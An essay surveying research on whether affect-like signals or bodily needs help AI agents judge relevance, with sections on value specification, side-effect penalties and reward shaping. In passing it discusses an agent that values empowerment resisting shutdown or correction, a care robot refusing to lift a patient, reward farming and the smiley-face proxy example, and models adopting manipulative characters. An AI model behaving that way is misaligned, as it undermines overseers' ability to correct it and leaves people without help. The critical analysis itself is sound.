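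Sometimes the search for a good reward finds something like a bodily need. In an experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), only eating counted towards the designer's goal, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. Of the 3,240 rewards tested, every one that beat the best reward based only on eating also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, about 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some agents with a stronger incentive to avoid thirst spent so much time drinking that they didn't eat enough.

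In another experiment, agents lived among boxes that stayed empty for the first half of their lives. The best reward encouraged them to open the empty boxes, so they already knew how to find and open boxes when food appeared. A suitable reward can therefore lead an agent to value something before it has any visible use, which helps when its environment changes.

The researchers chose these rewards by testing thousands of them in the kind of environment the agents would face. The penalty for thirst encodes the fact that water helps with eating, which the other agents had to learn. A fair comparison would have given those agents the same information in another form, such as a model in which thirst prevents eating.

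### A network that can damage its own learning

Damasio and Man, who had proposed machines with something to lose, later built a simple example with Hartmut Neven of Google. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits that could also affect how it learned. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate, which is how much it changes in response to each error, and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. The network could accept or refuse each effect:

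1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, it labels the current digit and predicts whether accepting it would raise or lower the learning rate.
2. It simulates learning from its recent images at the new rate and records its accuracy.
3. It does the same at its present rate.
4. It accepts the digit if the new rate gives better accuracy.

The researchers made the world unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that every 0 might count as a 9. With no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the homeostatic one. With a swap every 100 images, the constant network fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. A network whose learning rate varied at random performed very unevenly.

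Man and colleagues credit the improvement to the network's having "skin in the game". But testing two learning rates on recent images and keeping the better one would probably also help a network with no needs. An ordinary program could try a slightly higher and a slightly lower rate every 100 images, without waiting for a suitable digit. Man and colleagues didn't compare their network with such a program or with standard methods that adjust learning automatically, such as Adam.

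The network is also less vulnerable than it sounds, at least in the published pseudocode. If it mistakes a 3 for an 8 and accepts it, its learning rate rises as it predicted, although a 3 should lower it. Misclassifying a digit therefore doesn't cause the unexpected harm that eating a poisonous mushroom by mistake would.

The experiment measured accuracy, not relevance judgment, because the network had to classify every image. A higher learning rate helps an agent drop outdated associations after the context changes, but it doesn't help the agent find what matters in the new context.

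### An agent that ranks its needs

In the case study *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (September 2026), Solms, Grimbly and colleagues describe a design that deals more directly with what matters to an agent at a given moment. Their agent lives in a simple virtual world and has three separate needs. They argue that an agent can't just add its needs together. An animal in a burning building might be at 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If it cared only about the total of 16, it could lower that total by moving away from the flames, and then suffocate.

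The agent chooses which need to attend to roughly as follows:

1. It infers the state of each need from imperfect signals, because it has no direct access to its simulated body.
2. It compares each need with the others and with the opportunities it detects now or expects later.
3. It gives priority to the need that most increases its confidence that it will survive. In technical terms, this choice has the lowest expected free energy, a score that favours plans likely to keep the agent in the states it prefers.
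4. It chooses an action to meet that need and checks whether the results match its expectations. Meanwhile it handles the other needs by routine.
5. It ranks the needs again.

The most urgent need doesn't always come first, because priority also depends on the opportunities available. Solms and colleagues compare this to someone who notices a full bladder only when a long lecture ends, unless the need becomes acute sooner.

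An agent that works this way could recognise when to drop one task for another, which is part of the between-context problem. But Solms and colleagues acknowledge that it still uses a single score to choose among plans, and they say only that the score must keep the needs distinct. A plain value signal can do that too. Suppose food and water each run from 0 to 5, and 0 is fatal. If the score is their sum, 5 and 0 ranks above 2 and 2, so the agent would choose the plan that kills it. Using the lower of the two numbers as the score avoids this, and few people would call that calculation a feeling.

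Solms and colleagues report no test results, but they predict that their agent would pass a test often used with animals. An animal passes if it keeps returning to a place where it received a pleasant drug with no nutritional value. The agent would pass by returning to a place where misleading signals make it infer that it is meeting a need. They add that passing wouldn't settle whether the agent feels anything, since a faulty sensor could produce the same behaviour.

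Several of the same researchers did run experiments on a related agent with a simpler rule. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) placed the agent on a six-by-six grid with food and water. It dies if it runs out of either. Staying on the water too long suffocates it but does not kill it. The agent reads its needs for food, water and air from three unreliable gauges, and a fourth gauge carries no useful information.

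The agent can make one gauge more accurate only by making the others less accurate. If it treats them all alike, each gives the right reading 65% of the time. If it concentrates on one, that gauge is right 90% of the time and each of the others about 57%. At every step it estimates each need as

need = (5 − level) / 5

and concentrates on the largest. If it believes that its food is at 2 and its water at 4, the needs are 0.6 and 0.2, so it attends to hunger.

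Across 11 layouts, this agent survived to the end of 41.4% of its trials, compared with 19.9% for an agent that treated all gauges alike. An agent that concentrated on its *least* urgent need did even worse, so unequal attention alone isn't enough. On easy layouts, this agent and one that always attended to hunger both survived about 83% of the time. But when food and water took turns as the more urgent need, the agent that switched its attention had a survival rate 23.5 percentage points higher.

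This is the best evidence from these experiments that an affect-like signal can improve selection, because the agent has to decide where to direct its limited sensing. But it chooses among only four gauges, all provided by its designers, and an engineer monitoring four fuel tanks could follow the same rule without feeling hunger. Urgency also isn't always a good guide to where to look, since an agent already certain that it is starving gains little from measuring its hunger more accurately.

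### Simulated hormones

Levinson and Agostino (2025), in *Every 28 Days the AI Dreams of Soft Skin and Burning Stars*, explicitly propose emotion as a way to tackle the frame problem. They cite de Sousa's view that emotions make the right things salient, and suggest that hormonal cycles could similarly narrow a language model's attention to what is relevant.

Researchers wrote formulas for the daily or monthly rise and fall of hormones such as oestrogen, testosterone and cortisol. They then turned the simulated levels into system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a user's question. Each prompt conveyed a mood and included details of an imagined situation, such as being in a hardware store in Argentina.

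Levinson and Agostino counted emotional words in the prompts and found, for example, that sad words were most common in the menstrual phase and happy words around ovulation. This shows that the prompts differed in tone, not that the models judged anything differently. They also gave a dozen models questions on reading comprehension, general knowledge, common sense and school science, with a monthly prompt, a daily prompt or just "You are a helpful assistant." Scores varied slightly with the simulated phase and hormone levels, but none of these trends was statistically significant.

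Levinson and Agostino didn't measure how well the models selected relevant facts. Another language model scored the answers for "correctness and relevance", but a relevant answer doesn't necessarily show how the model that wrote it found the facts it needed. They also didn't examine the models' attention, and their questions required little selection.

Levinson and Agostino report that the hormonal prompts consistently beat the neutral prompt on two of the four question sets. However, the neutral prompt was a single short sentence, while the others contained moods, places and other details. Irrelevant text alone can change a model's answers, so they would have needed a prompt of similar length and detail, with no hormones or emotions in it, to test whether the hormonal content made the difference.

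### The missing control

None of these studies compares an affect-like signal with an equally informative signal that has no affective design:

| Study | Compared with | What a matched control would need |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, worms | Reward for eating only; random movement | The same record of recent actions, used without a bonus |
| Singh and colleagues, thirst | Rewards that ignore thirst | The information that thirst prevents eating |
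| Sorg and colleagues | The same, plus an agent with a better memory | The same record, without the better model |
| Man and colleagues | Constant and random learning rates | The same test of learning rates, without needs |
| Grimbly and colleagues | Equal, reversed and fixed attention | The same estimates of need, used only to choose goals |
| Levinson and Agostino | A one-sentence prompt | An equally detailed prompt without emotion |
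| Solms and colleagues | No experiment | All of the above comparisons are still to come |

None of the seven includes this comparison. Sorg and colleagues come closest. In their study, the agent without the affect-like signal performed better, but it had both a memory and a better model of its world. In the older work that Moerland and colleagues reviewed, many teams compared their agents with non-emotional ones, which is a weaker test unless both have the same information.

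If the control signal carries the same information as the affect-like signal and has all the same effects, it is also functional affect. A defender of affect could then rightly object that comparing the two cannot show an advantage for affect. A useful experiment would give both agents the same information and vary what that information influences.

A test could compare two versions of Grimbly's agent that estimate hunger and thirst in the same way. In one version, the estimates would change only which need the agent tries to satisfy, while in the other they would also change which gauge it reads most accurately. If the second version survived longer, its advantage would come from letting a need influence perception as well as choice, which is one of the effects that separate functional valence from a plain score. Grimbly and colleagues name a comparison of this kind as their next experiment.

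## What this means for specifying an agent's values

Grimbly's foraging agent could do little damage because its world contained almost nothing except food and water. A household robot can break things, wake a baby or let the cat out. Its builders face the problem of value specification, which is to state or train what an agent should care about so that it acts well in situations nobody listed.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for moving a box across a room and loses 0.01 points for each step. The direct route takes five steps and knocks over a vase, while the route around it takes seven. The robot earns 0.95 if it breaks the vase and 0.93 if it doesn't, so it breaks the vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains more generally that an objective about one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the others, and notes in a footnote that this seems related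 to the frame problem.

The designer can penalize the robot half a point for breaking a vase, but the robot may then go round the vase and through wet paint. Nobody can write a penalty for every bad effect. Values also have exceptions. If a child is choking on the far side of the room, the robot should go straight through the vase. So the designer would have to foresee everything that might matter in a context and every context in which it stops mattering. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, adds that most of the work would remain even with a short list. A buyer with only 24 criteria, such as safety and elegance, would still have to score each product on all of them and decide how much each criterion counts.

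Designers have therefore looked for a general penalty on side effects. One idea is to penalise any difference between the world as it is and as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments, warns that a robot with this rule may undo its own good work. After watering a dying plant, it would have a reason to let the plant die, since the plant would have died without it. Penalising every change, whoever caused it, would be worse, because the robot would try to stop people from changing anything.

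*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) describes a more promising penalty, based on how much the agent's actions change its ability to achieve some other goal, even one chosen at random. A robot that breaks the vase can no longer do anything that requires an intact vase, so it can be penalized even though nobody mentioned vases. In simulated worlds, a single random goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects. But this method measures harm by what the agent can still do, and a robot that makes a joke at a funeral hurts the widow without losing any abilities.

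### Building in affect

Someone who thinks emotion picks out what is relevant would give the robot something like alarm, which rises when the vase wobbles, and something like sympathy, which makes people's distress unpleasant for it. Damasio supports this approach. Crable reports in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that Damasio thinks an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

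Damasio, Leonardo Christov-Moore and others argue that agents without affect would resemble psychopaths. A psychopath can work out what other people feel, and say suitable things about it, without being moved by their suffering. AI systems also learn to recognise and imitate emotions. On this argument, they may be even more dangerous than psychopaths, who at least fear what might happen to themselves.

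Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, finds that AI agents and psychopaths both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, yet can reason well about how to reach a goal. But an AI agent gets its goals from other people, while psychopaths have their own. This difference suggests a strong objection to the comparison. Psychopaths do harm because they want things like money or status and other people's suffering doesn't hold them back. A machine without affect lacks both the restraint and the wants. If engineers gave it needs but no sympathy, it would become more like a psychopath.

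Damasio could correctly reply that a machine can do just as much harm while pursuing a goal somebody gave it, and the box-moving robot is an example. But a penalty of half a point would have stopped the robot from breaking the vase, without it needing any sympathy.

Sympathy also doesn't guarantee that an agent will notice when someone needs it. *Feeling, caring, knowing*, a study of boys with psychopathic tendencies and boys with autism, cites evidence that autistic people find others' distress unpleasant but have more trouble understanding other people's points of view. Autistic people seem to show as much concern as anyone else when the other person's point of view is made clear to them.

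Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex provide more direct evidence about emotion and moral judgment. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues, including Damasio, gave moral dilemmas to six such patients. Like other people, the patients rejected harming someone for selfish reasons. But they were more likely than others to approve of a repellent act that would save more lives, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding with it.

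The experimenters supplied the relevant facts, so the patients didn't have to find them. The difference was in how much each fact counted, which fits the evidence from gambling that this damage more clearly affects how people rank facts than whether they notice them. These patients had grown up with normal emotions, so the study can't show what an agent that never had emotions would learn.

Critics have questioned what the study shows about emotion. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel objected that many of the dilemmas didn't really set the greater good against a moral rule. Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza doubted that the patients were left with only cool reasoning. They think such patients lose particular feelings, such as compassion and guilt, rather than emotion in general. In a bargaining game, similar patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do, apparently out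 of anger. If Moll and de Oliveira-Souza are right, designers who want to give an agent emotion would have to choose which emotions to add, how strong to make them and what should set them off. Those choices would be part of specifying the agent's values.

This design typically fails when the agent looks after its feelings instead of what they are about. A robot distressed by the sight of broken china, for example, can shut the kitchen door so that it no longer sees the pieces. Human sympathy also favours some people over others, so a designer who copied it would have to remove that bias. *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) notes that people tend to avoid empathising with strangers and grow tired of empathising, whereas ChatGPT's expressions of empathy showed no such reluctance towards strangers. However, expressing sympathy isn't the same as having it.

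### Building in needs

Those who think relevance requires a body with needs would first give the agent something to lose. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that care for others can grow out of such needs:

1. The agent is part of its world, so the world can damage its sensors, its motors and its ability to learn.
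2. Some damage is permanent. Unless the agent keeps working to maintain itself, it will end up in a state in which it can no longer do anything.
3. Over a long life, its best protection is "empowerment", which is roughly its ability to bring about many different futures.
4. Other agents can open up or close off those futures, so it has a reason to keep its partners alive and capable.
5. Because it has no fixed boundary between itself and its surroundings, it can come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

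Such a robot might well avoid breaking the vase. It would have learned from its own injuries to be careful about anything it can't reverse, and breaking glass is much harder to reverse than taking the lid off a jar.

The argument that an agent that needs partners will also care about people is weaker. An agent has a reason to help those it depends on, but a care robot should also help a patient who will never be of any use to it. Experiments suggest that care requires something more than need. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained agents with needs in three simple worlds. The agents didn't help a partner when they could only observe its condition, but they did when the researchers linked their internal states so that the partner's distress made their own condition worse.

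Christov-Moore and colleagues regard results like this as support. They also cite a simulation in which an agent, without being told to help, gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move around more. But that agent took the pet's state into account, and Yoshida and Man had made the partner's distress matter to the agent in their experiment, so designers would still have to specify whose distress matters.

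This design typically fails by producing an agent with interests of its own. Shutdown leaves an agent with no futures to choose from, so an agent that values empowerment has a strong reason to avoid it. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares our priorities. But this second claim assumes shared priorities, and securing those is most of the problem designers have to solve.

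Less dramatic conflicts are likely too. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes an artificial agent whose requests and refusals help keep it going, and leaves open how people will treat it. For example, a care robot may refuse to lift a patient because its joints are wearing out. The patient still needs to be lifted, even if the robot is right about its joints.

### Training a value function

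A value signal alone is typically not enough. A designer can train the robot with rewards until its value function gives low estimates to plans that end in broken vases, but the robot tends to pursue the measure instead of what it was meant to measure, as teachers do when they teach to the test. Heylighen recounts an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a machine judges human happiness by the number of smiling faces and fills the universe with tiny smileys.

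Extra rewards meant to direct attention are easy to exploit in this way. Suppose the robot starts at the door and has to pass the vase to deliver its box. When it reaches the vase, it can either deliver the box, which earns a reward of 4 and ends the task, or go back to the door. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. To make the robot notice the vase, the designer gives it a bonus of 1 every time it reaches the vase.

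If the robot goes to the vase and then delivers the box, it earns 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If it walks back and forth forever, it collects the bonus on every other step and earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. So the best policy is never to deliver the box.

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of bonus can't be farmed like this. The designer gives each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number for how promising it is, and pays the agent for each move to a new state *s*′:

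bonus = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *γ* is the discount, 0.9 in this example. The agent gains when it enters a promising state but pays when it leaves. Suppose the vase has a potential of 1, while the door and the end of the task have a potential of 0:

- **From the door to the vase**, the bonus is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9.
- **From the vase back to the door**, it is 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1.
- **From the vase to the end of the task**, it is also −1, which reduces the reward for delivery from 4 to 3.

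A round trip now earns 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, and delivering the box earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6, the same as with no bonus at all:

| Plan | No bonus | 1 for each visit to the vase | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the vase, then deliver the box | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Walk back and forth forever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

This works for any route because leaving a state cancels the bonus for entering it, after discounting. Over a whole run, the bonuses add up to −Φ(starting state) whatever the agent does, so they can't change which plan is best.

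A signal of this form can therefore safely influence what an agent tries first and how fast it learns. If the designer gives high potentials to the wrong states, the agent may learn more slowly, but the best policy stays the same. The novelty bonus that helped Singh's simulated bird find worms had no such guarantee, and the researchers had to check it against the number of worms eaten. Signals modelled on affect need the same care, because an agent that is rewarded for relief but not penalized for becoming frightened has a reason to frighten itself repeatedly.

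Because potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, it also preserves any flaws in the original reward. If that reward ignores the vase, the robot may learn to look at the vase sooner but will still knock it over when doing so saves two steps. Shaping can therefore help an agent find what is relevant to the values it has, but it can't supply a value that the designer left out.

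### Relying on values learned from text

If relevance can be learned from prediction, a designer can tell a language model to move a box and expect it to go round a vase in its path, because that is what a sensible person would do. Heylighen explains in evolutionary terms why this should work. Natural selection eliminates animals that eat poison, but it has also given animals internal substitutes for selection, such as a bitter taste that makes them spit out a berry in time. Values like these act as relevance filters because they determine which parts of the world an animal attends to.

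On Heylighen's account, language models learn human filters from human writing. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word answers, and a model avoids searching through them by going straight to continuations that people would find plausible. So if someone asks it to design a better paperclip factory, it won't suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal, doesn't apply to language models. In Heylighen's view, a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no filters for relevance and would face the frame problem again, because it could never list everything that might get in its way, such as hurricanes, termites and nesting birds.

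However, a relevance filter can serve purposes other than the ones it evolved for. A con man may notice as quickly as a widow's friends do that she is lonely and has savings. He knows what matters to her and uses it against her. Likewise, a model could need human values to judge what is relevant but not act on them. It also wouldn't need a complete list of obstacles to be dangerous, since people get rid of rivals without first listing everything that could get in their way.

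Human writing also contains plenty of bad behaviour that models can imitate. Crable describes a model that was told the capital of Germany is Paris and then began making racist remarks and talking about killing people. The psychologist Roshni Lulla has found it easy to get models to adopt callous and manipulative characters. Relying on text typically fails in this way because the model's values depend on which kind of writer or character the situation calls up. Heylighen accepts that models need further training and guardrails, but Lulla's adviser Jonas Kaplan points out that a model flexible enough to be useful in ways nobody anticipated can also do unanticipated harm.

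### Whether models notice what is morally relevant

*Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as, roughly, a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. This description doesn't mention feelings, so researchers can test a machine for such sensitivity without first settling whether it feels anything.

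Most tests of moral judgment make the relevant facts too easy to detect. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) points out that the writer of a moral dilemma usually leaves out irrelevant details, such as the weather and the furniture, and uses words like "steal" that immediately show what is at stake. The paper reports two experiments on whether this matters. In one, six language models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 published dilemmas. In the other, they responded to 12 new stories that avoided morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details. Nearly 600 people in each experiment compared pairs of responses and chose, among other things, which one better identified the morally important features.

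Converted from the study's statistical estimates, these are each model's chances of beating the human response on that question:

| Model | Published dilemmas | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

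Of the six models tested, all now old, four beat people when the writer had already picked out what mattered, but none did when the models had to find it themselves. The models gave reasons for the features they did name about as well as people did. But the new stories were less likely to be in the models' training data, so unfamiliarity could explain part of the drop. The researchers had also picked the best human response to each story, and GPT-4o had helped to rewrite the stories. Professional philosophers did no better than other people, which may mean that the judges were rewarding something other than moral skill.

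Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether models make the opposite mistake of being swayed by something that doesn't matter. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A text might describe a picnic or a foul smell. They placed these before moral questions, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and measured how likely the model was to choose the action that follows common moral rules.

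Unpleasant texts made the models less likely to make the moral choice, lowering the probability by at most a little over 10% compared with neutral texts. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, had the largest overall drop after unpleasant texts, more than 30% on average, even when the right answer was obvious. Neutral and pleasant texts also made this model worse, so most of its drop wasn't due to unpleasantness. Images had much smaller effects. When the models judged other people's behaviour instead of choosing an action, the texts had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4.1, the largest model tested.

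Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to them. Letting the models reason first reduced the effect but didn't remove it. One model reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood because of an untidy roommate, and used this to predict what the user would do. It treated a question about what is right as a question about what someone is likely to do, which is a natural mistake for a system trained on prediction.

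Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which a pleasant smell made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so. If those results are right, giving an agent human-like moods could make its moral judgment less reliable.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied what 14 fairly small models use internally to judge conduct. They compared pairs of phrases that differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, with pairs that differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. The attention heads that mattered most for moral judgments mattered about equally for the other kinds of judgment. The models could still tell the five standards apart. When asked which standard a phrase involved, they gave the highest probability to the human judges' choice 81% to 92% of the time, compared with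 20% for guessing.

This is some evidence against the comparison with psychopaths, who fail to distinguish moral rules from conventions, according to studies that Nerantzi cites. It also fits the view that a general value signal can substitute for moral emotion, at least in judging conduct that someone has already described.

Noticing is harder to test, because even Kilov and colleagues told the models to look for morally relevant features, and the box-moving robot gets no such instruction. A closer test would give an agent an ordinary job, such as clearing out a shared folder, and hide one unremarkable fact that should change what it does, such as a note that the folder holds a colleague's only copy of her thesis. The researchers would then see whether the agent stops before deleting the thesis.
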